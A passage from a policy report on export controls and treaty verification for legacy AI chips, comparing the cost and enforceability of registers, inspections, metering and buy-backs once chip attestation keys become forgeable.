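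General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, finance, use or service an item they know was exported illegally. For a smuggled chip, the rule covers repair shops and lenders as well as the owner, but it doesn't help when a seller can't account for a chip it sold lawfully.

The November rule comes closest to imposing a duty that covers chips already installed. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence "or face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). WilmerHale notes that the bureau doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

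WilmerHale also questions whether Congress has given BIS the power to impose all of the rule. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service was outside the EAR, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. Moran reports that NVIDIA says it would support legislation authorising the new rules.

An order requiring every foreign owner to prove its chips are still in place would stretch the existing statute further, because the owner wouldn't be exporting, transferring or renting out anything. Congress would do better to grant that power expressly, years before the cut-off. It would also need a separate law for chips installed in the United States, which a treaty binding the country would have to cover too. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the new data-centre control doesn't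 cover those chips because nobody has exported them.

### Levers over present owners

Without that power, the authority can still make an owner's cooperation a condition of something the owner wants.

| Lever | Honest owner | Reseller | Smuggler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing future sales | Strong if it plans to buy more | Strong, because it needs supply | Weak: a front company may never buy again |
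| Withholding repairs and drivers | Hurts the owner and gives the authority no evidence | Moderate: lowers the resale price | Weak: old drivers keep working |
| Cloud and loan contracts | Strong when contracts come up for renewal | Weak, unless it borrows against its stock | None |
| Bond | Affordable if its records are good | Strong if the bond is large enough | None: it will not post one |

**Future sales.** Burga's proposal shows how to link sales to security. He wanted BIS to let a company in certain countries import only 200 H100-class chips a year without a licence, down from 1,700, unless BIS had certified the chip model as secure. The November rule removed the licence exception he wanted to amend, but other parts of the design are still useful. Manufacturers would have to prove that their security works, and BIS could revoke a model's certification if the security failed, as it would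 after a key break.

Revocation would affect only new sales of that model. To reach older chips, the authority should consider a buyer's whole fleet when the buyer applies for new ones. For example, a cloud company that applies for 2,000 new chips would first have to account for its 8,000 legacy chips. In countries where exports don't normally need a licence, BIS could use the November rule's "is informed" provision, which lets it notify companies individually that they need a licence to ship specified items to certain recipients.

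The new monthly reports on shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries would help more if they identified individual chips. National Law Review's list of the required details includes the parties, destination, product, quantity and date, but not serial numbers. Commerce could also require serial numbers and the chips' public keys.

This leverage lasts only as long as the owner wants American chips. Tang and Tran report that Beijing has sometimes made import approvals conditional on purchases of Chinese chips, and warn that each new American condition may shorten how long the United States has any leverage. An authority should therefore ask for inspection access and omit less important demands.

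**Repairs and drivers.** NVIDIA has said that its location software does not let it disable a chip, so it can only withhold services such as repairs and driver updates. Cutting off security updates would hurt the wrong people, because it would expose honest owners' customers to attack while smugglers could keep running old drivers. Refusing warranty repairs would not affect the many chips whose warranties will have run out. If a warranty lasts three years, it will have expired by the end of 2031 on every legacy chip sold before the end of 2028.

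When an owner sends in a faulty GPU for repair, the manufacturer can compare its serial number and markings with the register and report a mismatch. An owner of smuggled chips would have to avoid official repairs to escape this check.

**Contracts.** Customers and lenders can demand proof even where an authority has no power to. A bank lending against GPUs wants to know they exist, and a company renting computing doesn't want its supplier to lose access to new chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not provide the information or protection that companies need under the November rule. Many will have the same gap when attestation fails. Some run for years, such as CoreWeave's A100 contract into 2029, so lawyers should add inspection rights to the contracts they are drafting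 now.

Resellers have few such contracts and may hold a chip for only a few weeks. The manufacturer has more influence over them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company in NVIDIA's partner programme with a regional hub in Malaysia. NVIDIA could require its partners to report the serial number and buyer of every chip they sell, including second-hand ones, and remove partners whose records don't match later inspections.

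A bond is money that a chip owner deposits, or an insurer guarantees, and that the owner forfeits for each chip it can't show inspectors. The less likely inspectors are to detect missing chips, the larger the bond has to be. Suppose a forbidden buyer pays $10,000 more per chip than a lawful one, and inspectors have a 95% chance of discovering that 100 of 10,000 chips are gone. To make selling those 100 chips unprofitable, the bond has to exceed $10,000 / 0.95, or about $10,500 per chip. If an insurer charged 2% a year to guarantee it, each chip would cost about $210 more per year, roughly a sixth of its electricity bill.

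Deterring small thefts requires a much larger bond. The same sample of 295 chips has only a 26% chance of revealing that ten are missing, so the bond would have to be about $38,600 per chip. The authority could instead charge a penalty of several times the normal bond for each missing chip when the owner has no innocent explanation.

None of these measures works against a smuggler who has already sold the chips and closed the company. The remaining option is to put pressure on countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system.

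### What a signature proves after the cut-off

The specimen clause for the cut-off still requires owners to answer challenges, although a valid answer no longer proves anything. An example shows why this makes sense. Suppose owners have diverted 2,000 of 100,000 legacy chips, and 1% of the other chips miss any given challenge because of faults and maintenance. A diverted chip appears to answer only if its owner can forge the reply.

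| Share of diverted chips whose owners can forge replies | Chance that a silent chip is diverted | Chance that a chip with a valid reply is diverted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0% |
| Half | 51% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 9% | 1.9% |

Before we check for a reply, the chance that any given chip has been diverted is 2%. In the last row, a valid reply barely changes that chance, but a missing reply still more than quadruples it.

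A missing reply should justify an inspection but not a penalty, because even when nobody can forge replies, a third of the chips that don't reply in this example are where they should be. The November rule's presumption against data centres that withhold customer information similarly leaves the exporter a way to resolve the doubt. A chip owner would do so by showing the chip to an inspector.

Contradictory replies are stronger evidence. Replies signed with one key might arrive from Singapore and Frankfurt within the same few milliseconds, or a reply might come from a chip that officials saw shredded. But after a key break, someone other than the owner could have forged one of these replies. A rival company or state that had the chip's public key could compute the private key and make the chip appear to be in Shenzhen. The authority should therefore consider only replies to its own challenges,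 sent through a connection it arranged with the owner. It should limit the resulting inspection to the chips in question and impose a penalty only on the basis of physical or documentary evidence.

Prosecutors will have the same difficulty, because an owner accused on the basis of a chip's signed reply from a prohibited location could say that someone forged it. A reply that the authority time-stamped before anyone could break the keys would be much harder to dispute.

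Older licences and contracts may say that a passed attestation is enough to show compliance. Unless the authority amends them, an owner could use a forged reply as a legal defence. A short amendment can state that, after the cut-off, a valid reply is neither proof of compliance nor a defence against a finding that a chip is missing.

### Owners who did nothing wrong

A company that bought H100s in 2023 did not choose their signature scheme and had no practical way to replace it. After the cut-off, it will have to admit inspectors and may get less for its chips when it resells them. It can fairly say that the authority has downgraded its hardware because of the manufacturer's design decision.

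Once attestation becomes forgeable, chips already sold can do as much computing as before, and their owners lose only a cheap way to prove where the chips are. That doesn't settle who should pay for a more expensive way. The authority can't simply exempt honest owners, because it will no longer have a cheap way to identify them.

Advance notice is a better answer, and the November rule shows what happens without it. BIS now says that renting computing to Chinese companies from third countries could already break a restriction it issued in October 2023. National Law Review's commentary mocks the idea that the ban had existed unnoticed all along, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. A cut-off should apply only to replies that owners give after it, and should not make earlier reliance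 on attestation an offence.

Starting with the next sale, sellers could warn each buyer that a chip's attestations will no longer be accepted after 2031. The November rule already requires exporters, in some cases, to give recipients a similar warning that a later change of use will need authorisation. Buyers who are warned can bargain for a lower price, so they have a weaker claim to assistance than those who bought in 2023.

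The authority should pay for inspections of earlier buyers' chips. Based on the staffing figures in the section on inspections, an annual visit to a site with 10,000 chips costs $20 to $31 per chip. If two inspectors spend a day checking a small owner's single eight-chip server, at $3,000 per inspector-day, the visit costs $750 per chip. Posting a chip to an inspection office would cost about $200 per check, so small owners should have that option.

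The manufacturer should also contribute, particularly for elliptic-curve chips it sold after NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. Trade-in credits would be the simplest way to do this.

The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. A Malaysian company now needs a licence to buy a second-hand H100 in Malaysia, while an American-owned competitor next door can buy one if its supplier files a monthly report. BIS bases the difference on the risk of diversion, but a forger can break either company's device keys just as easily. After the cut-off, both should be subject to inspection, with each company's record determining how often.

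### Changing treaty rules without renegotiating

Under a treaty, the largest chip owners may be governments or companies those governments protect, and the inspectorate cannot pressure them by withholding future sales. The parties need a way to change the verification rules quickly when attestation fails.

New START set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle questions about compliance and inspections. The American and Russian delegations were supposed to meet at least twice a year unless they agreed otherwise. Article XV let them use the commission to change the treaty's protocol, which contained the detailed inspection procedures, as long as the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. Any larger change was an amendment and had to be ratified, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

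Replacing remote attestation with site visits would probably be too large a change for such a commission to make. A party would have a good case that admitting inspectors to another hundred data centres is a new obligation. The treaty should therefore include the extra inspections from the start but leave them inactive until the cut-off. The commission could then decide practical matters, such as how inspectors protect customers' data.

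The commission also depended on both sides attending. In August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection under a clause that allowed temporary exemptions in exceptional cases. That November, it postponed a commission meeting in Cairo the day before it was to start. The meeting never took place, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. A party that had secretly broken device keys could delay in the same way while its forged replies continued to pass verification.

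World Trade Organization (WTO) members automatically adopt a panel's ruling in a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it, which makes delay harder. But the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, and by December 2019 the body could no longer hear cases. It now has no judges, so a losing country can stall a ruling by appealing it. An automatic rule can fail if one of its steps depends on a body whose appointments a party can block.

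For AI chips, the parties should agree on these terms before they sign:

1. *Cut-off.* On the agreed date, or earlier if a trigger brings it forward, valid replies from legacy chips stop counting as proof. The commission does not vote on this.
2. *Fallback.* An annex sets the number of inspections, the sample sizes and the inspectors' rights of access. These take effect on the same day.
3. *Time allowed.* The commission has 60 days to agree on changes to the annex's practical details. If it doesn't, the annex applies as written.
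4. *Exemptions.* A party may close a site to inspectors for no more than 30 days a year. After that, the site counts at its full capacity.
5. *Appointments.* If a party doesn't name its members of the expert panel within 30 days, an outside official named in the treaty appoints them.

The fallback has to be strict enough to detect cheating but tolerable for both sides. If one party preferred it to attestation, that party would have a reason to set off a trigger early. If both prefer a version better suited to their own sites, they have a reason to negotiate during the 60 days.

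These terms can't stop a party from leaving. New START allowed either side to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. But a formal withdrawal warns the other side at once, whereas a party that keeps postponing meetings can hide its intentions for a year or more.

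## Comparing cost and enforceability on one example fleet

An authority with a limited budget has to choose among these measures, and a worked example shows what each one buys. Take 100,000 legacy chips at 40 declared sites in six countries. Ten large sites hold 8,800 chips each and thirty small ones hold 400 each, in servers of eight. The authority has six options:

1. *Do nothing.* It goes on accepting signed replies as proof and asks owners to explain any chip that falls silent.
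2. *Cut-off alone.* Replies stop counting as proof, but owners must still answer challenges. The authority hires nobody to replace them.
3. *Cut-off with an unverified tier.* The authority also keeps a register, owners declare their chips site by site twice a year, and a chip counts in full until its owner proves that it is gone.
4. *Tier with sampled inspections.* Inspectors also visit every site once a year, on a date they choose.
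5. *Tier with separate metering.* Legacy chips sit in their own halls with their own electricity meters, which the authority reads each quarter while every chip runs at full load.
6. *Buy-back.* The authority buys the chips and destroys them.

### What the figures assume

Nobody appears to have published cost estimates for these options. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would order an analysis of what chip security mechanisms cost, which suggests that Congress doesn't have one either. Most of the inputs below are therefore illustrative.

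The cost of an inspector is the best documented. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the head of BIS asks Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and the number of posts from 299 to 669, which is about $484,000 for each added post. The figures in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) give almost the same cost per post, and the previous year's request, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), gives $469,000. At $484,000 a year, an inspector who spends 100 days a year on site costs about $4,840 per on-site day.

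The failure rate matters because an owner can sell a chip and claim that it broke. The working range so far has been 5–9% a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a much lower figure from the study of the Delta supercomputer, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs a year. That is only about five chips a year on one research machine, so the example uses the whole range.

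| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Ten sites of 8,800 chips, thirty of 400, constant for five years | Illustrative |
| Regulator's cost per post | $484,000 a year | Kessler |
| Days on site per inspector | 100 a year | Illustrative |
| Checking one server | Two inspectors for an hour, plus two hours of a technician's time at $100 an hour | Illustrative |
| Rent lost while a chip is off or under test | $2 an hour | Illustrative |
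| Cut-off alone | Two posts for two years | Illustrative |
| Unverified tier | Four posts, $2 million of software, $1 million of manufacturer's records, $10,000 per site declaration | Illustrative |
| Metering | 70 meters at $50,000 each, $100,000 of owner's work per meter, two analysts, two inspector-days per meter a year | Illustrative |
| Chip price | $20,000 now, $2,500 to $3,750 after a steep fall | Blockworks for the first, the AFP report for the second |
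| Permanent failures | 0.45% to 9% a year | Avellar and Grunewald for the low end |

The costs exclude the servers that time chips' replies, because newer chips will need those anyway. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of these servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is many times the earlier IAPS estimate of under $1 million for several years, so an authority should get its own quotation before relying on either.

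Inspections of a large site should have a 95% chance of detecting that 100 chips are missing. By the sampling formula, inspectors would need to check 260 chips in about 235 servers, which takes 59 inspector-days. At a small site, detecting that ten chips are missing would mean opening about 45 of the 50 servers, so the inspectors may as well check all 50, which takes 12.5 inspector-days. The 40 visits add up to 962 inspector-days a year, enough work for ten inspectors. For comparison, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

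### Six options side by side

Costs are in millions of dollars over five years and exclude what the authority already spends on checking replies. Options 4 and 5 include the cost of the tier.

| Option | Cost to regulator / manufacturer / owners | Smallest diversion it would probably detect if the owner can't forge replies | The same if the owner can | Delay before detection | Consent needed | Likeliest way it fails |
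|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do nothing | 0 / 0 / 0 | Dozens to hundreds of chips at a large site | None | Weeks; never if forged | None | Owner reports sold chips as broken, or forges replies |
| 2. Cut-off alone | 2 / 0 / 0 | The same as doing nothing | None | Weeks; never if forged | New licence or treaty terms | Nobody follows up |
| 3. Tier | 12 / 1 / 4 | 1 chip | None | About a month; never if forged | Owners must declare chips | False declarations that forged replies support |
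| 4. Tier and inspections | 36 / 1 / 8 | 1 chip | 100 at a large site, 1 at a small one | Up to a year if forged | Owner and host government | Inspectors count labels without testing chips |
| 5. Tier and metering | 23 / 1 / 15 | 1 chip | About 220 in one hall, 40 at a small site | Up to three months if forged | Owner, and usually the host government | Owner runs heaters in place of chips |
| 6. Buy-back | 250 to 2,000 / 0 / 0 | 1 chip if every owner must sell; otherwise none | The same | Until the deadline for selling | Sellers, and a legislature to pay | Owners of diverted chips never come forward |

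A cut-off alone detects the same things as doing nothing. It changes what a reply proves, but the authority still sees the same replies and the same failures to reply. Its main benefit is legal, since an owner can no longer answer an accusation by pointing to a valid signature. That is worth $2 million, but an authority that stopped there would have given up its evidence without replacing it.

The tier is unexpectedly effective against an owner who can't forge attestations. Under option 1, such an owner can sell a chip and report it as failed when it stops attesting. A large site would report about 40 dead chips a year at the low failure rate and up to 790 at the high one, so sales would be easy to hide among them. Under the tier, the owner has to produce the dead chip or keep counting it. This stops the owner from passing off sales as failures, at a cost of about $34 per chip a year.

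Inspections and metering cost similar amounts, $45 million and $39 million in total. The regulator bears most of the cost of inspections, while metering shifts more of the cost to owners, who have to rewire halls and interrupt customers' work for the full-load readings. Metering reveals a half-empty hall within three months, whereas annual inspections can take a year, but metering can't distinguish individual chips.

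A buy-back detects missing chips only if it is compulsory, because every owner must then hand over their chips, and any they can't hand over must be missing. An American authority can't force a sale in Malaysia. In a voluntary scheme, it would buy chips from honest owners and learn nothing about the others.

### How inspections have failed in practice

The 95% figure for inspections assumes that inspectors test the chips, and recent cases show how replicas can deceive inspectors who don't. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes a scheme that allegedly sent $510 million of servers to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. The accused allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas and, before a Commerce Department visit, used a hair dryer to move serial-number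 stickers onto them.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the server maker's own auditors had already counted 2,107 servers there in August. One defendant pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A second has pleaded not guilty, and a third is at large.

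Checking more chips doesn't help if inspectors only read the stickers. If they had switched on even one randomly chosen replica and requested a signed reply, the replica would have failed the test. Avellar and Grunewald likewise recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and use attestation from a powered-on chip as confirmation.

Comparing an order with the buyer's data centre is a cheaper check, and it would have stopped a sale in Taiwan before any chips shipped. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes a company that ordered 130 servers and showed inspectors a working data centre that lacked the racks, power or bandwidth to run them. The sale went ahead anyway, allegedly with help from the sellers' employees, and 74 servers reached China.

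Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agency's staffing. This could move much of the $24 million cost of inspectors from the regulator to exporters. But the sellers' employees wanted the sale, and in the warehouse case one of the manufacturer's auditors was allegedly staying with a buyer during the count. The authority should choose the auditor for each visit and pay them from a common fund, so that no auditor depends on the company they check.

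The delays in the table run only to the first solid evidence, and penalties take much longer. Prosecutors charged the warehouse defendants about ten months after the alleged shipments. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports an October 2026 arrest over shipments that allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024. When BIS wrote its 2026 request, its enforcement officers averaged 26 open cases and 19 further leads each, so a new finding may have to wait.

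Penalties can still deter an owner with assets. According to Peters (2026), who heads export enforcement at BIS, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Suppose an owner sells ten chips for $30,000 each, which is $10,000 more than a lawful buyer would pay. The extra profit is $100,000 and the maximum fine is $600,000. The annual sample has only a 26% chance of finding ten missing chips at a large site, but the expected fine is still about $156,000, which exceeds the extra profit. However, Peters considers the current maximum too low to deter, and authorities often settle for less. Fines also don't deter a front company with nothing to seize.

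### Smugglers without keys, and a state that may have them

The order of preference among the options differs a good deal between export licensing and a treaty. Under export licensing, the opponents are resellers and small cloud companies that can't break keys. Under a treaty, we assume that one state has declared the whole fleet, including some sites on an ally's territory, and may own a machine that breaks keys.

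| Rank | Export licensing, smugglers can't forge | Treaty, one state might forge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tier | Tier and inspections |
| 2 | Tier and inspections | Buy-back, as an agreed retirement of chips |
| 3 | Do nothing | Tier and metering |
| 4 | Cut-off alone | Tier |
| 5 | Tier and metering | Cut-off alone |
| 6 | Buy-back | Do nothing |

Doing nothing ranks third against smugglers because it is free and catches most large diversions. It drops to last against a state that can forge attestations, because it then supplies false evidence of compliance every day. The tier loses its lead against such a state for the same reason, though it still prevents the state from claiming a discount on chips it can't prove it has.

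Inspections come second under export licensing because timing replies can't cover every chip. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can answer a timing server only after someone has installed and networked it, so the server can't detect chips in transit or in a warehouse, where the replicas were. An export authority could start with the tier and send inspectors only to stored stock, chips that don't reply and risky buyers.

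Agreed retirement rises because a treaty can make it compulsory for both sides, and each state can compensate its own owners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a harsher alternative, under which holders must switch off any chips whose activity the treaty body can't verify, and inspectors or other approved means must keep confirming that the chips stay off. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off this fleet would cost about $1.75 billion a year in lost rent. After 14 months, the lost rent would exceed the cost of buying the chips at today's price. Two resident inspectors at each of the 40 sites would cost another $39 million a year.

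A state is the stronger opponent, but checking its fleet takes less sampling because a treaty body wants to know whether thousands of chips are missing. About 300 checks across the whole fleet would detect 1,000 missing chips with 95% confidence. They would take roughly 75 inspector-days, compared with 962 for the annual programme. The state would have to freeze movements between sites during the inspection. Otherwise, it could move chips ahead of the inspectors so that they were counted twice. The most likely failure is that the state stops admitting inspectors, as Russia did under New START.

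Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timed replies as a continuous first line of detection, with video or on-site checks when something looks wrong. They rate timed replies as highly effective even against buyers with state backing, but that rating applies only while the keys are secure. A forged reply would never prompt a visit, so a treaty body also has to pick sites at random.

### Changing the inputs

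The totals below are in millions of dollars over five years, for the regulator, manufacturer and owners combined. Each row changes only one input.

| Change | Tier and inspections | Tier and metering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 39 |
| An inspector costs $240,000 a year | 33 | 38 |
| An inspector costs $780,000 a year | 60 | 41 |
| The same chips at 10 sites of 10,000 | 33 | 32 |
| The same chips at 250 sites of 400 | 127 | 96 |

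The low estimate of an inspector's cost is the Congressional Budget Office's figure for pay and benefits alone. The high estimate, $780,000 a year, is the $19.5 million in the 2026 request for overseas enforcement divided by the 25 officers Kessler counted abroad. It is too high if the money also pays for other things. Inspections cost less than the tier as long as an inspector costs less than about $350,000 a year. Even at the high estimate, the tier and inspections together cost only 3% of what the fleet is worth today.

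The number of sites matters more. Spreading the fleet over 250 small sites almost triples the cost of inspections, because sampling saves nothing at a site with only 50 servers and inspectors have to open all 12,500. The 250-site row also leaves out the extra travel time. An authority can avoid much of this cost by having small owners mail chips to an inspection office. Checking 12 randomly chosen chips from each site at $200 per check would cost $3 million over five years, compared with $76 million for inspectors. These checks would detect the loss of a quarter of a site's chips but would usually miss the loss of ten. An owner who moves small stocks into one large hall saves the regulator money and could reasonably pay a lower inspection fee.

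The date of a break affects when to start inspections more than what to buy. Inspections add about $28 million to the cost of the tier over five years, which is roughly what the authority would overspend if no break came in that time. If the break instead came two years before the inspectors did, owners might use forged replies to divert 1% of the fleet, or 1,000 chips, each year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion reached China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that value, owners would divert $72 million to $100 million of chips over the two years.

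The comparison favours starting early, though less clearly for an export authority, because smugglers might not get access to a machine until years after a state did. If only one break in four led to smuggling within those two years, the expected loss would be $18 million to $25 million, slightly less than inspections would cost. Such an authority could build the tier on schedule and inspect only the riskier sites until it saw evidence of forgery for hire.

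### An order of work

A regulator starting in December 2026 can take the first five steps without predicting when keys will break, because each step helps against smugglers now.

1. *Build the register by the end of 2027.* The manufacturer supplies the serial number and public key of every legacy chip, and owners add its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible in under a year.
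2. *Start time-stamping replies at once.* Nobody can create this archive afterwards.
3. *Change the inspection procedure.* Inspectors test randomly chosen servers instead of counting labels. While the keys are sound, a signed challenge is the cheapest way to expose replicas.
4. *Check the building before the sale.* The exporter compares a large order with the site's racks, power contract and cooling, and asks for a signed lease. In the Taiwanese case, the buyer showed only a quotation.
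5. *Put inspection rights and notice of the cut-off into every new licence and resale approval.*

The next four steps prepare for the cut-off, and the regulator can adjust their scale as evidence about quantum computers comes in.

6. *Run a trial in 2028.* Inspecting two large and five small sites would take about 180 inspector-days and cost roughly $900,000. The trial should measure how long a server takes to check, how many chips really fail and what owners spend, since these are the weakest numbers in the example.
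7. *Have ten inspectors trained by the end of 2029.* This means recruiting in 2028. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found 52 of the bureau's 585 funded posts vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.
8. *Fit meters selectively.* An export authority should begin with large sites whose records don't reconcile. A treaty body should require them at every large site, since a state may turn inspectors away but leave the meters running.
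9. *Leave buying until last.* Once prices have fallen to $2,500 to $3,750, the 12,000 chips at the thirty small sites would cost $30 million to $45 million. Inspecting those sites for five years costs about $9 million, so the regulator should buy only where an owner can't host inspectors or is about to sell to someone it can't reach.
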